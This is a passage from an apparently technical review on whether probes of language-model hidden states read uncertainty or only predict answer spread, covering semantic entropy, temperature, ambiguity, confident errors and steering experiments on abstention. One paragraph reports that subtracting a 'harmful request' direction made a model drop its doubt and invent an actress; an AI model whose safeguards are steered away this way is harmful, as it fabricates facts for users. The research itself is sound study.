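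Paris: 0.6 / (0.2 × √(2π)) = 1.20

Lyon: 0.4 / (0.05 × √(2π)) = 3.19

Lyon gets the higher score even though Paris is the more likely answer, and neither score can be a probability because both are above 1. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If the Paris cloud were four times as wide as the Lyon cloud in all 16 dimensions, the difference in width alone would favour Lyon by a factor of 4¹⁶, about four billion.

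To get a probability for Paris, you would have to find the region of embeddings that mean Paris and integrate the density over it. But embeddings reflect similarity, and answers can be similar without meaning the same thing. For example, "1968" and "1969" probably have similar embeddings, so a single cloud could easily cover both, even though they are incompatible answers to the same question. The cloud weights πₖ add up to 1, but training doesn't make each cloud correspond to one meaning.

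### Numerical answers

Numbers avoid this problem because they are ordered. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of comma-separated numbers and sampled 100 predictions of the next number in each series. They trained networks to predict the distribution of these samples from the hidden states at the last comma, before the model had written a digit.

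Their networks predict seven quantiles. The 75 per cent quantile, for example, is the value that three quarters of the model's predictions fall below. To learn a quantile τ, a network minimises the pinball loss between its guess q and each sample y:

loss = max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

For τ = 0.9, a guess that is too low by 1 adds 0.9 to the loss, and one that is too high by 1 adds 0.1. The guess with the lowest average loss is therefore the value with 90 per cent of the samples below it.

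The forecasts were well calibrated on new series of the same kinds. The predicted 50 per cent intervals contained 48 to 53 per cent of the model's samples, and the 90 per cent intervals contained about 91 per cent. Predicted and actual spread were strongly correlated across series, so the networks were adjusting the width of the intervals to each series.

A quantile assigns a probability to a specific claim. If the predicted 75 per cent quantile is 3.2, the forecast probability that the model will name a number below 3.2 is 0.75. Of all the results in this area, predicting quantiles comes closest to reading a distribution over propositions from the hidden state before the model answers, although the probability is still about what the model will write.

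First-token entropy is also a less plausible explanation here. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so a number that starts with 1 could be 1.9 or 1,900. The networks that predicted the mean, the median and the model's top answer still got the order of magnitude right more than 90 per cent of the time.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the network relies on information about the input, because the next number in a series tends to resemble the earlier ones. On series with values between −1 and 1, the network predicted the model's average answer with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for a crude baseline that used the average of the series and 0.087 for another that repeated its last value. The series came from seven simple families, such as sine waves and random noise, and a network trained on the numbers themselves might have learned to forecast much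 of what the language model would predict. Piskorz and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### The probability of a meaning

In *Beyond Tokens*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to speed up text generation by predicting the probability of a meaning directly. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger model checks it. The usual check goes token by token, so it can reject a draft that differs only in wording from what the larger model would write. Dong and colleagues instead check the meaning of a whole reasoning step.

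For training, they had a model write 20 versions of the next step, grouped them by two-way entailment and used each group's share as the label. If 8 of the 20 meant the same thing, each of those 8 got a label of 0.4. A three-layer network learned to predict these shares from hidden states, with one network for each model. The system then accepts a drafted step with probability

min(1, p / q)

where p is the predicted probability of the step's meaning under the larger model and q is the same under the draft model. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, it accepts the step half the time.

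This output is a number between 0 and 1 for one particular meaning, which neither a semantic entropy probe nor an embedding density provides. But the network reads the hidden states averaged over all the tokens of the drafted step, so it makes its prediction only after the step has been written. The method can therefore score a supplied meaning, but it doesn't show that the state before the step contains a list of possible meanings with their probabilities. Also, many reasoning steps, such as a decision to try a substitution, are not claims that could be true or false.

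The system made two 32-billion-parameter models 2.7 and 2.1 times faster, but reduced their accuracy by 4.9 and 3.9 per cent. When Dong and colleagues replaced the predicted probabilities with random ones, the system's accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition maths problems, fell from 0.892 to 0.775. The predictions therefore contain useful information, but speed and accuracy don't measure how closely the predictions match the sampled shares.

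### How much does the trained network supply?

None of these networks is a linear probe, so each could compute things that the hidden state doesn't hold in a readable form. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about states that seem to reveal options a model did not take. The model may have worked out those options, the state may encode facts that imply them, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. More than one of these can be true.

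The network's design affects how well it predicts. Piskorz and colleagues split their prediction into an order of magnitude and a scaled value, which cut the error by 33 to 42 per cent compared with an ordinary network on the same hidden states. They conclude that a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. By the same reasoning, a successful probe may have done some of the computation itself, rather than reading a finished answer from the hidden state. Their forecasts also depended on the training data. On real-world series, the 90 per cent intervals covered 88.5 per cent of samples when the network had trained on the same datasets, 82.1 per cent after training on other real ones, and 67.7 per cent after training only on artificial series.

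Phillips and colleagues found that wider or deeper networks did no better, and they infer that the prompt's hidden state limits performance. They may be right, but they trained every network on the same 4,000 questions, so too little data could also explain the result. Adding states from more layers improved performance for two of the three models they tried and worsened it for the third, a drop they attribute to overfitting.

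*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used far more data, up to 500,000 chat prompts with four sampled answers each, but predicted the average hidden state over the answer rather than the answer's meaning. From the hidden state at the last prompt token of Qwen3.5-9B, a linear map explained 78 per cent of the variance in these averages across prompts, and a three-layer network explained slightly more, 84 per cent.

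They also tried to predict one model's answers from another model's reading of the prompt. The table gives results for a network that forecasts the whole distribution of answer states, trained on 100,000 prompts:

| Model predicted | Source of the prompt's states | Variance explained in the average answer | Rank correlation between predicted and actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Itself | 0.83 | 0.76 |
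| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Itself | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.34 |

An older model's hidden states gave nearly as good a forecast as the model's own, so most of the forecast must rest on information that any competent model picks up from the prompt, such as the topic and the kind of reply it calls for. The Gemma results also show that a network can predict the average answer well but predict how much the answers vary poorly.

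The same explanation would fit Semantic Self-Distillation. Its networks have between 600,000 and 10 million weights, too few to store the answers to trivia questions they have never seen. To put a high density on the director the model will name, they would have to get the name from the hidden state. But they could learn from 4,000 questions roughly where directors' names lie among the embeddings. That would let them reject a river as the answer but not choose between four plausible options, a task on which they did little better than guessing. Phillips and colleagues report no control that uses another model's states or the question's text alone, so the networks' success with mismatched answers may not depend on anything specific to the model that wrote the answers.

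## What does the probe predict when spread and uncertainty come apart?

When asked who directed a film, a model will usually give varying answers if it doesn't know and consistent ones if it does. On such questions, a probe that detects the model's uncertainty about the facts would give much the same output as one that only predicts how much the model's sampled answers will vary. To tell which of these a probe is doing, we need cases where the model is uncertain but its answers agree, or where it knows the facts but its answers vary.

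A semantic entropy probe is trained to match labels that measure spread. If the training set includes many questions on which the model knows the facts but its answers vary, the probe will learn to predict high entropy for them, whatever else the hidden state contains. A better test of whether a probe tracks uncertainty or spread would train it only on questions where the two are both high or both low, then apply it to questions where they differ. None of the studies below ran that test. Most of them measured the entropy of sampled answers, which shows what labels a probe would have to match but not what it would predict.

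### Questions with several right answers

Suppose two models are asked to name a desert animal. The first gives ten answers equally often and assigns each a high probability of being correct. The second guesses at random among ten animals. Both have a semantic entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. If the probe measures the spread of answers, its output should be high for both models, but if it measures uncertainty, its output should be low for the first.

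*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how such questions affect sampled entropy. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked information needed to answer it. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1, on these questions and compared 16 measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy. None of the measures used hidden states.

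The models were about as accurate when several answers were acceptable as when only one was. Yet their uncertainty scores rose even when they answered correctly, so right answers became harder to tell from wrong ones. The study scores each measure by how much accuracy improves when one discards the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy's average score fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several right answers. (The fall was not universal. For two of the models, some of the 16 measures did slightly better on questions with several answers.)

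On these questions, an answer's share of the samples can also differ from a person's credence that it is correct. The shares must add up to 1, so if the samples are split equally among ten answers, each gets 0.1. But a person can be almost certain that camels live in the desert and that scorpions do, because both can be true.

Evidence from actual probes is indirect. Kossen and colleagues suspect that their probe benefited from the reverse pattern in BioASQ, where yes/no questions leave little room for spread. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to separate uncertainty about the facts from the variety of possible replies. The matched questions would be a good test of a semantic entropy probe trained only on questions with one right answer. If its output rose for "Name one of the two main factions", that would favour the spread reading.

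### Questions that leave something out

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?". Someone could know the winner of every championship that year and still not know which one the question is about. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from an unclear question aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. An unclear question might produce varied answers even from a well-informed model.

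When a question was ambiguous, the models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never asked what it meant. They mostly chose one interpretation and answered consistently, although human annotators had checked that no interpretation was clearly more likely than the others. Uncertainty scores were lower for these questions than for ordinary questions that the models got wrong. If the probe predicts how spread out the model's answers will be, its output should therefore be fairly low for these questions. If it instead registers doubt about which answer the questioner wants, its output should be high.

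Agreement among answers can also hide ambiguity when different interpretations of a question have the same answer. "Which club won the title in 2024?" could refer to Spain's football league or to the Champions League, but Real Madrid won both. *From Answers to Interpretations* therefore estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations of a question rather than from the answers. This worked better than the answer-based methods it was compared with, but its average AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions was only 0.63.

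*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure it tested, uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with information about whether the question is ambiguous. The same entropy seems to indicate a different chance of error for clear and ambiguous questions, so a probe that estimates only entropy would miss this difference. Methods that separate ambiguity from the model's own uncertainty usually rewrite the question several times or consult several models, which *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) considers too slow for answering medical questions in real time.

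### Confident errors

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied errors that models make with apparent certainty even though they can give the right answer. To find out what each model knew, they asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times, once choosing the most likely token at each step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a model as knowing an answer if all six responses were right. By this measure, the models knew about 66 per cent of the answers in TriviaQA and 31 per cent of those in Natural Questions, a set of Google searches.

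Next they put harmless text, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?", before the same questions and cut the number of worked examples in the prompt from three to one. The models then gave wrong answers to between 4 and 14 per cent of the questions they knew the answers to, depending on the model, the dataset and the kind of text added. In one case, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

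Simhi and colleagues identified confident errors by measuring semantic entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 1, using DeBERTa to group the answers. They set the threshold between certain and uncertain where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. They also tried two measures based on the probability of the answer's first token. Across all three measures, between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors counted as certain. By semantic entropy, 11 per cent of Mistral's errors counted as certain on TriviaQA and 20 per cent on Natural Questions. For the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, the share ranged from 15 to 31 per cent.

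These are shares of the errors a model made despite knowing the answer, not of all its answers. For Mistral, they equal roughly 0.6 per cent of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 1.8 per cent of those it knew in Natural Questions. Confident errors were therefore uncommon, but they were not purely random. On Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two prompts overlapped by 13 to 27 per cent on average, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for randomly chosen errors.

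*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports a much higher figure for a broader category. In some datasets, when all of a model's sampled answers agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. That figure includes questions to which the model had never learned the right answer.

The spread reading predicts a low output from the probe for all these errors. The uncertainty reading also allows a low output, because people are often sure of things that are false. Someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a high credence in a false proposition and will give that answer every time. Low entropy may accurately reflect this kind of misplaced confidence, so confident errors alone don't refute the claim that the probe reads a credence.

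The design of *HACK* raises a harder problem for that claim. In a confident error, the model gives the right answer six times out of six, then consistently gives a wrong one after reading text that adds no information about the subject. If low entropy means high credence, the model would have to be confident of one answer under the first prompt and of an incompatible answer under the second, and it is hard to see either as its settled view.

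The two readings would differ more clearly if a model's answers agreed while its hidden state indicated uncertainty. Liang and colleagues describe one example, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gives the same wrong answer to a maths question across samples, but its hidden state lies close to a direction that they associate with uncertainty. They present it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If it is common, a semantic entropy probe would learn to ignore this sign of uncertainty, because such questions are labelled as low entropy.

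Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain information about confident errors that isn't apparent from sampled answers. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise wrong answers, which caught a larger share of the confident errors than methods based on the variety or probability of sampled answers. The probes did better still when confident errors made up 65 per cent of the wrong answers used in training. But these probes predicted correctness from the hidden state after the answer, so the results don't show that a semantic entropy probe would detect confident errors before the model answers.

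In long answers, spread can also shrink because of what the model has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured sampled semantic entropy for false claims made by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in the run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. For example, a model that has given a painter the wrong birthplace may then consistently name a school in that town. The later answers agree because they all start from the same mistake, so their agreement is no reason to think that the model has become more certain of the birthplace.

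### Changing the temperature

Simhi and colleagues also repeated their semantic entropy measurements for the Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 and found even more confident errors than at 1. (They show this in a plot without giving percentages.)

A simple case shows why. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.5, this means squaring them:

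0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

The answers now have probabilities of 94 and 6 per cent, and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities would be 67 and 33 per cent, and the entropy would be 0.64.

The probe reads the same hidden state at every temperature, so its output doesn't change. We would expect this if the probe measures the model's uncertainty, since the operator's choice of temperature shouldn't affect what the model takes to be true. But we would also expect it if the probe predicts spread, because a probe trained on labels from one temperature predicts the spread at that temperature. A second probe could be trained on labels from temperature 0.5, and each would be right about the spread at its own temperature. If a probe's output measures the model's uncertainty, we need a reason to trust one of these probes over the other.

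One might object that the temperature makes little difference, because the labels only say whether a question's entropy is high or low compared with the rest of the dataset. If a lower temperature reduces every entropy but keeps the questions in the same order, the labels may hardly change. The order does stay the same when every question has only two possible answers. With more answers, it can reverse. The table gives the entropy of two questions with one-token answers, computed under three sampling settings:

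| Sampling setting | Two answers, at 60% and 40% | One answer at 80%, twenty at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no filter | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 0.5, no filter | 0.62 | 0.03 |

Without a filter, the question with many rare answers has higher entropy than the other question at a temperature of 1, but much lower entropy at 0.5. So probes trained at these two temperatures could rank the questions in opposite orders and both be right.

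Someone who thinks the probe predicts uncertainty can reply that a temperature of 1 is special, because pretraining computes its loss from the model's probabilities at that temperature and adjusts them to fit the text. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that pretraining makes models calibrated is also about these probabilities. On this view, the operator distorts the model's distribution by sampling at 0.5, and only labels from a temperature of 1 reflect the model's own uncertainty.

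This is a good reason to prefer one temperature, but it doesn't justify the labels that Kossen and colleagues used. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, and pretraining applies neither filter. In the table, the top-p filter alone reverses the order of the two questions. Top-k has no effect there because neither question has more than 50 possible answers. If a question had 100 equally likely one-token answers, top-k would lower the entropy from 4.61 to 3.91. To rely on the reply, researchers would have to train probes on unfiltered samples and check whether the results hold.

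The reply is also weaker for models that have had further training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had models answer survey questions in the roles of different people and compared the answers with Pew polling results. Raising the temperature brought the answers closer to those results. According to the title, an instruction-tuned model may be able to describe a distribution correctly even though its samples don't follow it. We therefore can't assume that the samples reflect everything the model has learned about how likely each answer is.

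It is less clear how much the settings matter in practice. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) computed token-entropy statistics for Phi-3.5-Mini's solutions to 500 maths problems, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1. The same statistics best distinguished right solutions from wrong ones at every temperature, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84. This suggests that reversals like the one in the table may be unusual, at least for that task. But the study used token entropy from finished solutions, not semantic entropy or a pre-answer probe.

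*Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) predicts when a speaker is about to finish. It sampled continuations of unfinished speech under six combinations of temperature and top-p. Looser settings made the continuations more varied but barely changed their average meaning. The cosine similarity between the average embeddings was above 0.94, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The average meaning was therefore more stable than the amount of variation, and semantic entropy depends only on the variation.

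The decoding method can move semantic entropy and predictive entropy, which ignores shared meaning, in opposite directions. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) tested CoT decoding, which starts answers with several different first tokens and continues each one. On programming tasks, semantic entropy rose by 29.4 per cent while predictive entropy fell by 12.5 per cent. The programs also worked better, so the extra spread did not reflect greater uncertainty.

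### Answers that take reasoning

Before multiplying 17 by 24, most people couldn't say whether the answer is 408 or 418, but they can be confident of getting the same result each time they work it out. A model that reasons before it answers may be in a similar position at the end of the question. The probe's output should then be high on the uncertainty reading, because the model has not yet reached an answer, but low on the spread reading, because the model's final answers will agree.

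The training labels in this case come from answers given after the reasoning, but a probe might still predict them from signs that the problem is hard. The closest evidence from a probe is Kirin's study of logic puzzles, though that probe predicted correctness rather than semantic entropy. The hidden state at the end of the prompt added little to what the puzzle's difficulty already predicted.

A direct test would measure each problem's entropy twice, once when the model answers immediately and once when it reasons first. The instruction to answer immediately or reason first should come after the token the probe reads, so that the hidden state is the same in both conditions. Researchers could train the probe on problems where both entropies are high or both are low, then test it on problems where only the immediate answers vary. A high output on these problems would suggest that the probe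 tracks whether the model already has an answer, while a low output would suggest that it predicts how much the answers will vary after reasoning.

Entropy does not reliably indicate whether a sampled solution is correct. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) averaged the next-token entropy over Qwen3-4B's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On the easy and medium problems, correct solutions had higher entropy than wrong ones at low temperatures and lower entropy at high temperatures. On hard problems, correct solutions did not consistently have low entropy. High entropy during reasoning may reflect a choice between several workable methods that may still lead to the same answer.

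*Why Don't You Know?* also includes a small test of two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using measures based only on the models' written output. These measures also became worse at identifying errors when the test included questions with several right answers or missing information.

### Noise in the training labels

Even if spread and uncertainty always went together, the probe's labels would be an imperfect measure of either. The question whose answers have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent has a true entropy of 0.50. A set of ten samples has an 11 per cent chance of missing the rarer answer, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 12 per cent chance of including it four or more times, which gives an estimate of almost 0.7. The same question could therefore be labelled "low" on one run and "high" on another.

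Random errors of this kind make a probe look worse than it is, because they affect the test labels as well as the training labels. Suppose half of the test questions truly have high entropy and random errors flip 10 per cent of the labels in each half. A probe that separated the two groups perfectly would have a measured AUROC of 0.90. Some of the gap between published AUROCs and 1 may therefore come from label errors rather than from missing information in the hidden state.

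Small samples also exaggerate how dominant the most common answer is. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, prove that this answer's share of the sample is too high on average, especially when two answers are almost equally likely. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the more common one in a sample of ten has an average share of 0.62. The researchers avoid this bias by identifying the most common answer in one set of samples and measuring its share in a separate set.

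Ciosek and colleagues reduce the noise by using the probabilities of the sampled strings as well as their counts. If a model writes "Paris" and "It's Paris", the probability of their shared meaning is at least the sum of the two strings' probabilities. Their estimator combines this lower bound with a prior estimate of how many meanings a question is likely to have. For detecting Llama-2-7B's errors on TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples per question, while the discrete estimate reached 0.734 with five. Training a probe on these better estimates would show how much of the probe's apparent error comes from noisy labels.

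More samples would not correct mistakes in grouping the answers, like the one that put a full date and its year in different classes. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the similar example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". Such mistakes should be more common for questions about dates and places, whose answers can vary in precision. A probe could learn to recognise these questions and reproduce the entailment model's mistakes, which would make it match the labels better.

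## Does the model use the information the probe reads?

A probe may read information that the model never uses, just as a mechanic can judge how fast an engine is turning from its sound even though the engine doesn't use the sound to run.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the hidden state and see what happens. Steering adds a vector v to the state while the model is running:

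h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If later layers use the information along v, the push should have a specific effect, such as more hedging, more abstentions ("I don't know") or more varied answers. This effect should also be larger than that of pushing along a random vector, because any strong push disturbs a model's output. For a fair comparison, the two pushes must disturb the model's output on unrelated text equally. This evidence matters to anyone who thinks that a credence has to guide what its holder does.

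### Why a good probe may steer badly

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, a = u + n and b = n, where u is 1 for uncertain questions and 0 for the rest, and n is unrelated variation, such as the length of the question. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because a − b equals u. But the difference between the average states of the two groups is (1, 0), because n has the same average in both.

If later layers use a but not b to decide whether to hedge, the best way to change the hedging is to push along (1, 0). The probe also needs b, to cancel the noise. A push of the same length along the probe's weights therefore raises a only 0.71 times as much, and it lowers b, which may disrupt something else.

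Ordinary probes seem to get a little of their accuracy from directions that hardly affect the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions that strongly affect the model's later computation. The restricted probes were much better than ordinary ones at steering the model, and their median accuracy at detecting concepts was only slightly lower (90.4 against 93.8 per cent).

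Attempts to steer with correctness probes have had mixed results. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's own weights, and none of them consistently made the model solve more puzzles. The tests were small, and they could have missed a signal that the model does use. For example, a model might use a signal of likely success to decide whether to answer, and strengthening that signal would not help it find a solution. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that adding a correctness probe's weights to the hidden state changed the model's output on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Erasing that direction also changed the output.

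### From the best probe to the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering along a whole family of directions in three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Up to a scale factor, the family is

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average states of two classes, such as true and false answers, Σ describes how much the states vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for this variation and separates the classes well, but when λ is very large, the direction is that of Δμ. In the example above, if n has a variance of 1, the formula gives (1 + λ, −1), which turns from the probe's direction towards (1, 0) as λ grows.

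They compared all directions with the size of the side effect held equal, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They tested two concepts, truthfulness on TruthfulQA and sentiment on Yelp reviews.

The best probe was never the best steering direction. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ, but the best steering directions were much closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering along Δμ did. In Gemma, Δμ barely separated true answers from false ones, but steering along it still changed the output.

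For sentiment, when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, a direction near the probe end had only 22 to 54 per cent of the effect of Δμ. The best probe had seemed to steer about as well as Δμ in an earlier comparison, but that comparison used long extracts from reviews for probing and short prompts for steering. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases.

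They also transferred directions between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC, while Δμ kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect. These percentages measure different things, and some of the loss may come from the map. Still, it seems easier to find a direction that detects a concept in several models than one that steers them all.

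Sadeghi and Becker computed these directions from a formula, and neither of their concepts was semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues trained their directions by logistic regression. Sadeghi and Becker's results still show that a semantic entropy probe's AUROC is a poor predictor of what would happen if someone pushed the hidden state along the probe's weights.

### Is the probe better than first-token entropy?

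The same study used PopQA to test a third concept, "unknown". The models answered each of 4,000 questions six times, once by always choosing the most likely token and five times by sampling. They were allowed to answer "I don't know". A question counted as unknown if none of the six answers was right. Sadeghi and Becker trained a pre-answer probe to predict this label and compared it with first-token entropy, the rival explanation for why such probes succeed.

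They sorted the wrong answers by what happened in the five samples. In an uncertain error, no sample was right and at most two repeated the original wrong answer. In a confident error, no sample was right and at least four repeated it. The comparison came out differently depending on which questions the scores had to separate:

| Questions to separate | Result (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Errors with a right answer among the samples, from errors without one | Probe ahead by 0.13 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma, not ahead in Qwen |
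| The same, with abstentions included | Probe ahead in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Uncertain errors from confident errors | Entropy ahead (0.69 to 0.87, against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe) |
| All questions with a right answer among the six, from all without one | Probe ahead by 0.15 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma, level in Qwen |

The first row is based on few questions, because only 33 to 71 errors per model had a right answer among the samples. The probe's AUROC in that row was also low, at 0.61 to 0.64.

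The large lead in the second row is probably because first-token entropy can't distinguish questions the model will answer with "I don't know" from those it will answer confidently. In both cases, the model can assign its first token a probability near 1. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, since it is zero for ten replies of "I don't know". A probe trained on "unknown" can learn to predict the abstention itself.

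The third row is the closest to semantic entropy, because uncertain and confident errors differ in how much the answers vary. Here first-token entropy did better than the probe, significantly so in Llama and Gemma. Its lowest score, 0.69 in Qwen, rises to 0.84 without the questions on which Qwen began by reasoning. Adding the probe to first-token entropy did not clearly improve the score in any model. But a semantic entropy probe might do better than this one, because it learns to predict the variation directly.

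### Steering towards "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker then pushed the hidden states along Δμ for "unknown", from the last token of the prompt onwards. The table shows the change in abstentions, in percentage points, with a random direction of equal side effect for comparison:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
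| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Steering along the direction mostly affects the answers the model was least sure of. By itself, this doesn't show that the direction carries the model's uncertainty, because random directions (last column) also turned more uncertain errors than confident ones into abstentions at every strength tested.

This might happen because the logit for "I don't know" is already closer to that of the model's answer when the model is uncertain. Suppose it is 1 below on a question the model is uncertain about and 5 below on one it is confident about. Anything that raises the logit for "I don't know" by 2 will change the first reply but not the second, even if it carries no information about uncertainty. The contrast between 44 and 5 points therefore can't show that Δμ represents uncertainty.

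At the same side effect, Δμ produced far more abstentions than the random control direction did, so it does affect whether the model abstains. It is less clear whether it does so by making the model uncertain. Abstentions made up between 68 and 92 per cent of the questions in the "unknown" class, so Δμ mainly separates questions on which the model will abstain from questions it will answer correctly. Adding Δμ could therefore only be making the model write "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction computed from wrong answers alone.

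The gap between probing and steering was also narrower for this concept. On uncertain errors, steering along the probe's direction raised abstention by 32 points in Llama, compared with 44 for Δμ. The two directions had similar effects in Qwen (28 points for the probe's direction and 30 for Δμ) and Gemma (18 for both). Steering rarely produced right answers. Even when at least one sampled answer was right, it corrected 3 to 11 per cent of errors, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for a random direction.

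### Abstention without uncertainty

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, asked Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B questions, each with a passage that either did or did not contain the answer. They instructed the models to write "unanswerable" when the answer was missing. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, at each layer and at several positions just before the reply. They kept the difference that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

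This direction was a good classifier, though slightly worse than a logistic regression on the dataset it came from. It transferred better to new datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 7.4 per cent on average, compared with 30.2 per cent for the logistic regression.

When Lavi and colleagues pushed along the direction at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8 per cent of unanswerable questions and 95.2 per cent of answerable ones. Pushing the opposite way reduced the rates to 19.4 and 2.0 per cent respectively. They conclude that the direction influences whether the models abstain, which seems right, although their main results don't include a comparison with a random direction.

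The steered model's high abstention rate on answerable questions fits two explanations. The direction may represent a judgement that the passage lacks the answer, so that steering with it makes the model abstain even when the answer is there. Or the direction may only make the model write "unanswerable". The selection procedure gives some support to the second explanation, because it favoured directions that promote that word. Asking the steered model whether the passage contains the answer, with "yes" and "no" as the options, could help distinguish the two. Steering should change this reply if the direction represents a judgement about the passage, but should have little effect if it only promotes the word "unanswerable".

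Models also abstain for reasons other than uncertainty. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things the model can't know, and harmful requests. To isolate the cause, they used pairs of prompts that differed by one phrase, such as "the 2006 film Casino Royale" and "the film Casino Royale". In Qwen3-4B, steering along each direction changed how often the model abstained, while steering along random vectors had no effect.

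The directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random vectors of the same size (2,560 entries). Steering along one direction also changed abstention on the other kind of prompt. For example, when Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model stopped expressing doubt about an unfamiliar film character and invented an actress who played her. An increase in abstention could therefore come from caution about harm rather than doubt about the facts.

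In one of their examples, after they added the direction for ambiguity, the model described the question as ambiguous in its written reasoning and asked which bill the user meant. A general tendency to refuse would not explain that wording, which suggests that the direction has a more specific effect.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. The probability a model gave to its chosen answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. This effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternatives they tested, including features of the question's text. A model's abstentions therefore follow its own distribution over answers and not just the question's topic.

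They then steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states for 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector did not just separate right answers from wrong ones. The model abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence.

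This is good evidence that the model uses something along the vector, but the way Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence makes it hard to say what. They ranked questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The low-confidence questions therefore already had a higher average probability of abstaining (0.27 against 0.12), and a vector built from them will partly be a direction for abstaining. They also found that steering worked mainly by moving probability from the abstention option to the answers, but this nearly restates the result, since the probabilities of the options add up to 1.

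### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

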